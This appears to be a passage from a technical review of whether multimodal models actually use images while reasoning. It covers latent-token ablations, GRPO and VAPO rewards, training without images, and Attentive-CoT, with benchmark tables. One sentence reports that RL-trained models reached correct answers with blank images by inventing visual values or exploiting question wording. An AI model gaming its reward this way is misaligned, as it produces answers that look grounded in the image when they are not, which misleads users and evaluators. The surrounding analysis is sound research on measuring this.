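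Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, found much the same in four models: Monet, LVR, ILVR and LanteRn. They replaced the models' latent tokens with zeros, noise or tokens from an unrelated picture, or removed them entirely. On V\* and on BLINK, a test of visual perception, each model stayed within two points of its normal accuracy under at least one of these changes.

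An unchanged answer is ambiguous for the same reasons as with an edited text trace, and because the model can still use the original image. The models might also have ignored their tokens only because the tokens were poor. Viveiros and colleagues tested this by supplying ideal tokens, computed from the correct helper image. On questions from VisCoT, which three of the four models had been trained on, accuracy rose by at most four points. LVR gained those four points, but it was just as accurate when it skipped the tokens.

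A large drop in accuracy after replacing the tokens can also be misleading. Setting Mirage's tokens close to zero cut its accuracy from 77.0% to 35.5%, because the model began repeating itself. *Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) gives a clear example with CoVT, a model whose tokens imitate the output of specialised vision systems. Random noise cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 21.4% on one benchmark, but noise with the same statistical distribution as the real tokens cut it only to 74.7%. CoVT's accuracy depended on the tokens having their usual distribution, but hardly on the information in them. A fair replacement should therefore resemble the real tokens but contain no information about the question.

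The models most likely don't use the tokens because they rarely needed them in training. In most of the training data, the helper image is a crop of a picture already in the model's input. Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn on pictures with the relevant area hidden, so that only the tokens contained it. LanteRn then scored 75% with ideal tokens and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones. After the same training with the area visible, it scored 78% to 80% in every condition.

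They also built a puzzle in which the model sees a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation, and has to apply the same rotation to another shape. The helper image shows the rotation being carried out, which the model can't read off the original picture. Accuracy was 86% with ideal tokens and 25% to 30% with uninformative ones, where guessing would give 25%. With tokens it produced itself, the model scored only 33%. Those tokens were almost identical from one question to the next, with an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. So a model that has learned to use informative tokens may still be unable to produce them.

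### When intermediate steps do matter

Damaging an intermediate step sometimes has a large effect. Zhang and colleagues trained models to write out a rough depth map before saying which of several marked points is closest to the camera. One version wrote the map as continuous vectors like those described above, and the other wrote it as discrete tokens, which the model picks from a fixed list as it does words.

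| Depth map | Model's own | Random | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, continuous | 68.6% | 67.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, discrete | 71.2% | 51.3% | 80.6% |
| LLaVA-13B, continuous | 74.5% | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| LLaVA-13B, discrete | 77.7% | 68.8% | 78.8% |

The discrete Qwen model did much worse with a random map and much better with a correct one. The improvement is the stronger evidence that the model uses the map, because a strange input can disrupt a model but is unlikely to make it more accurate by accident.

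The continuous version shows why a higher score doesn't prove that the model uses what the tokens contain. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 58.9% when trained to give only the answer, and adding continuous tokens raised that by nearly ten points. More than eight of those points remained when the tokens were random. Learning to predict depth may have improved the model's perception in general, or the extra positions may have helped regardless of what they held. The two kinds of map aren't perfectly comparable, though, because the discrete one used 100 tokens and the continuous one for Qwen used four.

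Written descriptions can also strongly influence the answer. Li and colleagues trained a model, CapImagine, to describe in words what a helper image would show. When another language model rewrote these descriptions to support a wrong conclusion, accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. Li and colleagues contrast this with Monet, whose answers were little affected by changes to its internal tokens, but the two tests are not equivalent because the tokens given to Monet did not support any answer. Giving Monet tokens from a picture in which the answer was different would have been a closer match.

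Some newer models generate pictures as they reason. In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 300 kinds of visual task, including mazes and Sudoku, and used them to compare more than 30 models that generate images, video, or images mixed with text. They report that corrupting or replacing the intermediate pictures can make the final answer worse or change it predictably. In the models that mix images and text, degrading the written reasoning had a limited effect compared with removing the pictures.

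The redirection is particularly informative because mere disruption wouldn't steer the model towards the answer that the substituted picture implies. Unlike the models with zoom tools, though, these models often produce their solution as a picture, and an intermediate picture can contain much of it. In the maze tasks, for instance, the training pictures show the complete route. A model that has learned to draw the route early may only need to copy it into its final picture, much as a model can copy an answer already stated in a one-sentence trace.

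## Can training make the reasoning rely on the image?

If models make mistakes because they use the image too little while reasoning, training them to use it more should improve their answers and make those answers depend more on the image, which researchers can test by changing or removing it. Higher accuracy alone could come from better algebra, and paying more attention to the image may not affect the answer.

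### What a reward for the right answer teaches

Developers train many open reasoning models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same question:

advantage = (reward for this response − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers the toy shelf question five times and gets it right twice. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, each right response has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if a right response mentions a red kite that isn't on the shelf, training reinforces that false mention along with the answer.

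Rewarding right answers still indirectly encourages the model to look at the image, because looking should make those answers more likely. But if guessing from the wording of the question works just as well, the reward favours neither approach. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) gives examples in which a model trained by reinforcement learning reached the right answer with a blank image or no image, by inventing visual values or exploiting the wording.

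### Training without the images

Researchers can measure how much of the improvement requires images by repeating the training without them and then testing the model with them. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. The model answered 17.5% of the test questions correctly before training. Training with the diagrams added 23.8 percentage points, and training with plain grey images instead added 12.5.

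Both trained models still needed the diagrams during the test, since without them neither scored more than five points above the starting model. A model can therefore get better at using images to solve problems without learning this from images. Learning the answer format explains little of the gain, because the shares were similar on questions where the starting model already gave a readable answer.

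In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on physics and mathematics problems after replacing every image with a black one. Their physics test presents each problem in four versions, ranging from text only to the whole problem in a picture. The table shows the gains from both studies in percentage points.

| Model | Test | Trained with images | Trained without | Share of gain |
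|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Geometry3K, no image in training | 23.8 | 13.7 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Geometry3K, grey image in training | 23.8 | 12.5 | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Physics, everything in the picture | 4.4 | 6.6 | 150% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | School mathematics (MMK12) | 21.2 | 19.1 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVerse | 9.6 | 3.9 | 41% |

The last two rows include only gains made after the model had mostly learned the answer format. In a single comparison on Geometry3K, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recovered 78% of the gain with grey images.

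The model seems to have learned mostly from the text of the problems. When Xiang and colleagues deleted a quarter of the training text as well as the images, Qwen3-VL-4B still gained about 27 points on MathVerse at its best. When they deleted all the text, the gain almost disappeared.

These shares show how much a model can learn without images, but not how much of the normal model's improvement came from text, because that model may have reached a similar score by learning different things. Real images also clearly helped Qwen3-VL-4B on two other physics tests.

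Xiang and colleagues also found that normal training widened the accuracy gap between the text-only and all-picture versions from 3.5 to 7.5 points. Accuracy on both versions rose a lot, however, so the relative gap grew only a little. Qwen3-VL-4B's score on the picture version was 65% of its text score before training and 59% after.

### Questions that require looking

Ye and colleagues then wrote questions whose wording reveals almost nothing about the answer. The model sees a plot of labelled points and has to give, for example, the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Each plot is paired with a nearly identical one that often has a different answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on these plots with an ordinary reward for correctness and format.

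On plots with 20 points, more crowded than any in training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced the test plots with grey images. Training on grey images produced essentially no gain, but this control is weaker than it seems because the model almost never got an answer right during that training, so it had very little to learn from.

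A better control kept the plots and added a written caption of each one to the prompt. The model trained this way earned nearly the full reward for correctness, but improved by only 12.0 points on the crowded plots, compared with 32.3 for models trained on the plots alone. So with the same images and reward, the model learned less about reading plots when it could get the answer from the text. This is good evidence that the choice of questions affects whether a model learns to look at the image.

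The test limited responses to 32 tokens, so the result is not evidence about long reasoning traces. The skill was also narrow. Training only on plots lowered accuracy on MathVista from 68.2% to 53.2%, although training on a mixture that was two-thirds ordinary questions avoided this loss and kept over 80% of the gain on crowded plots.

More training on ordinary questions may even weaken visual skills. In two runs of 400 steps on Geometry3K with real images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its accuracy at locating a named point in both plots of a pair fell from 45.5% to about 41%. These runs also changed the vision encoder, which stayed fixed in the shorter runs, so it isn't clear that the length of training caused this drop.

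### Do early answers reveal visual forgetting?

Several methods try to bring the image back later in a reasoning trace. Sun and colleagues, who ran the image-removal test described earlier, carried visual information forward as the model reasoned. Qwen Look Again (2025) trained models to attend to the image again while reasoning.

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* tested the premise behind such methods that models gradually stop using the image. The researchers interrupted three reasoning models (R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1) at different points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. As the models reasoned for longer, accuracy rose at first, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it ended a little over two points below its peak.

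The *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* slides include a photograph of four white cats. Without reasoning, the model answered six. When it reasoned in full, it listed five cats and answered five. When the researchers stopped its reasoning after it had described only two, it answered four. It cannot have got four by counting the cats in its text, so it was probably using the image or guessing.

GPT-5 classified 55% of Vision-R1's errors as misperceptions and 33% as mistakes of logic. For more than half of the misperceptions, stopping the reasoning at some earlier point gave the right answer. But this method counts a success if any of many stopping points gives the right answer, and it leaves out correct answers that stopping early would have made wrong. Stopping at a single fixed point corrected only 4.5% to 8.8% of errors.

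The researchers also tried two remedies that needed no training. One showed the model the image again at four points in the trace, and the other inserted sentences such as "I have to look back" at similar points. On four benchmarks, the repeated image raised Vision-R1's average accuracy by 1.3 points and the sentences raised it by 0.6.

The paper takes this as confirmation that forgetting the image causes the errors. However, the repeated image appeared in a user turn, while the sentences were in the model's own response. Shi and colleagues found that a user's request can prompt a much more effective check than a similar remark in the trace, so the user turn may explain some of the image's advantage.

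### Rewarding what the model can see mid-trace

VAPO, the training method in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tests whether the model can still judge facts about the image while it reasons. GPT-5 first writes 20 short claims about each training image, half true and half false. The training program then picks 20 random points in each reasoning trace. At each point, it gives the model the text so far and one of the claims, and prompts it to judge whether the claim is correct. The model's replies aren't added to the trace.

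The perception reward gives more weight to later checks:

perception reward = Σₖ wₖsₖ ÷ Σₖ wₖ, where wₖ = exp(1.5 × position of check k)

Here sₖ is 1 if the model judges claim k correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and the position runs from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end. Suppose there are three checks, at positions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the model fails only the last one, it earns 0.51, and if it fails only the first, it earns 0.80. The total reward is:

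total reward = accuracy reward + format reward + 0.1 × perception reward (only if the answer is right)

The perception reward can have more influence than 0.1 suggests, because GRPO compares responses within a group. If all five responses are right and correctly formatted, they differ only in perception reward, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 39,000 questions and compared VAPO with ordinary GRPO. They also tried replacing the perception reward with a reward for attention to the image. These are average scores on six benchmarks:

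| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| GRPO | 51.6% |
| GRPO with a reward for attention | 51.8% |
| VAPO | 56.0% |

The gain over GRPO also appeared in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whose average rose from 64.9% with GRPO to 68.8% with VAPO.

Extra data doesn't explain the improvement. In smaller runs, adding the claims to the training set as ordinary questions raised the average from 49.0% to 49.3%, while using the same number of claims for VAPO's checks raised it to 51.0%. The content of the claims also mattered. With the full 20 checks, the average was 52.5% for visual claims and 49.8% for claims that relied on outside knowledge or logic.

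VAPO's advantage over GRPO averaged 4.8 points on the three mathematics and logic benchmarks and 4.0 on the three general ones. This doesn't support the paper's description of VAPO as particularly effective on tasks that rely heavily on vision. That description is based on a comparison with Vision-R1, which was trained on different data.

VAPO clearly improved the skill it rewarded. Late in a trace, the starting model judged claims barely better than chance, while the trained model was right about 90% of the time. But a model can learn to judge claims when asked and still not use that ability in its own reasoning. It could also judge some claims from what it has already written, so the reward may favour traces that describe more of the picture. GPT-5 wrote the claims without seeing the question, which reduced this risk, and VAPO's traces were about as long as those of comparable models.

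The paper also shows higher attention to the image late in the trace, in a selected example. It doesn't report whether removing or swapping the image mid-trace affects the model's answers more after training than before. VAPO improves accuracy and the ability to judge visual claims, but whether it makes the answers causally depend more on the image is unknown. The traces were also short, averaging 284 tokens, whereas some thinking models write thousands.

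### Training attention directly

*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. The model learns to imitate step-by-step traces written by GPT-5-mini, and the method, Attentive-CoT, adds two terms to the ordinary training loss. The first penalises early confidence in the answer:

commitment loss = average over the trace of log(1 + πₜ ÷ π_answer)

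Here πₜ is the probability that the model would write the first token of the correct answer at point t in the trace, and π_answer is that probability where the answer belongs. If π_answer is 0.9, an early probability of 0.6 costs 0.51 and one of 0.03 costs only 0.03. The second term rewards visual attention:

attention loss = −(average over the trace of log visual attention)

Doubling the visual attention of every token in the trace lowers this loss by 0.69, regardless of which part of the image the attention falls on.

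The visual dependence score, described earlier, comes from blanking the image but keeping a reference trace:

visual dependence = (1/T) Σₜ [log ℓₜ(y*) with the image − log ℓₜ(y*) with a blank image]

Here ℓₜ(y*) is the probability of the correct answer after t tokens, as in EC-AUC. A dependence score of 0.69 means the image typically doubles this probability. The attention ratio, described earlier, is lower when the trace gets relatively more of the attention to the image.

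They tested the two loss terms separately in Qwen2.5-VL-3B on CLEVR's rendered scenes:

| Training | Accuracy | Attention ratio | Visual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 0.547 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary training on traces | 84.2% | 0.386 | 0.41 |
| With commitment loss | 84.7% | 0.314 | 0.42 |
| With attention loss | 85.6% | 0.244 | 0.43 |
| With both | 86.5% | 0.230 | 0.43 |

Compared with ordinary training, using both terms cut the attention ratio by 40% but raised visual dependence by only 0.02, so visual dependence was still below the untrained model's level. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but probably not because the answers depended much more on the image.

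Results for other models were more favourable. Across six models and three datasets, Attentive-CoT raised both accuracy and visual dependence in 16 of 18 model-dataset pairs, compared with ordinary training. But larger increases in dependence didn't come with larger gains in accuracy (the correlation was −0.35). On charts, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's dependence rose from 0.60 to 0.83 while its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. InternVL3.5-4B gained nine points of accuracy on CLEVR, though its dependence rose by only 0.06.

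A drop in visual dependence isn't necessarily bad. Ordinary training lowered it in 15 of the 18 cases, which the researchers attribute to greater reliance on textual priors, meaning what the model predicts from the text alone. But the score uses a correct reference trace. Once that trace lists the red car, brick, cup and drum, the model can answer "four" without the image, so low dependence may only show that it has learned to use the trace. The researchers also kept only traces whose last line contained the correct answer, so by the end the model could copy that answer.

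A test on 500 charts and rendered scenes gives better evidence. The researchers hid the part of each image needed for the answer and measured how far confidence in the correct answer fell. On CLEVR, it fell by 28 points after ordinary training and 60 after Attentive-CoT. On charts, it fell by 16 points after ordinary training and 44 after Attentive-CoT. This suggests that Attentive-CoT made answers depend more on the relevant part of the image. Hiding an equally large but irrelevant area would have helped to rule out a general sensitivity to damaged images. The images were also altered from the start, so the test can't show whether the model looked at them again during the trace.

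Even with this training, reasoning did not always help. On charts, all six models were 0.3 to 3.1 points more accurate when trained to answer directly than when trained with Attentive-CoT to reason first. On CLEVR, five of the six were more accurate when they reasoned with Attentive-CoT.

Training can also target dependence on the image instead of attention to it. Ye and colleagues describe PAPO, which trains a model to respond differently when part of the image is masked. This comes closer to targeting causal dependence, because it changes the evidence and compares the outputs. But a model could also satisfy the objective by responding erratically to masked images, without getting any better at reading intact ones.
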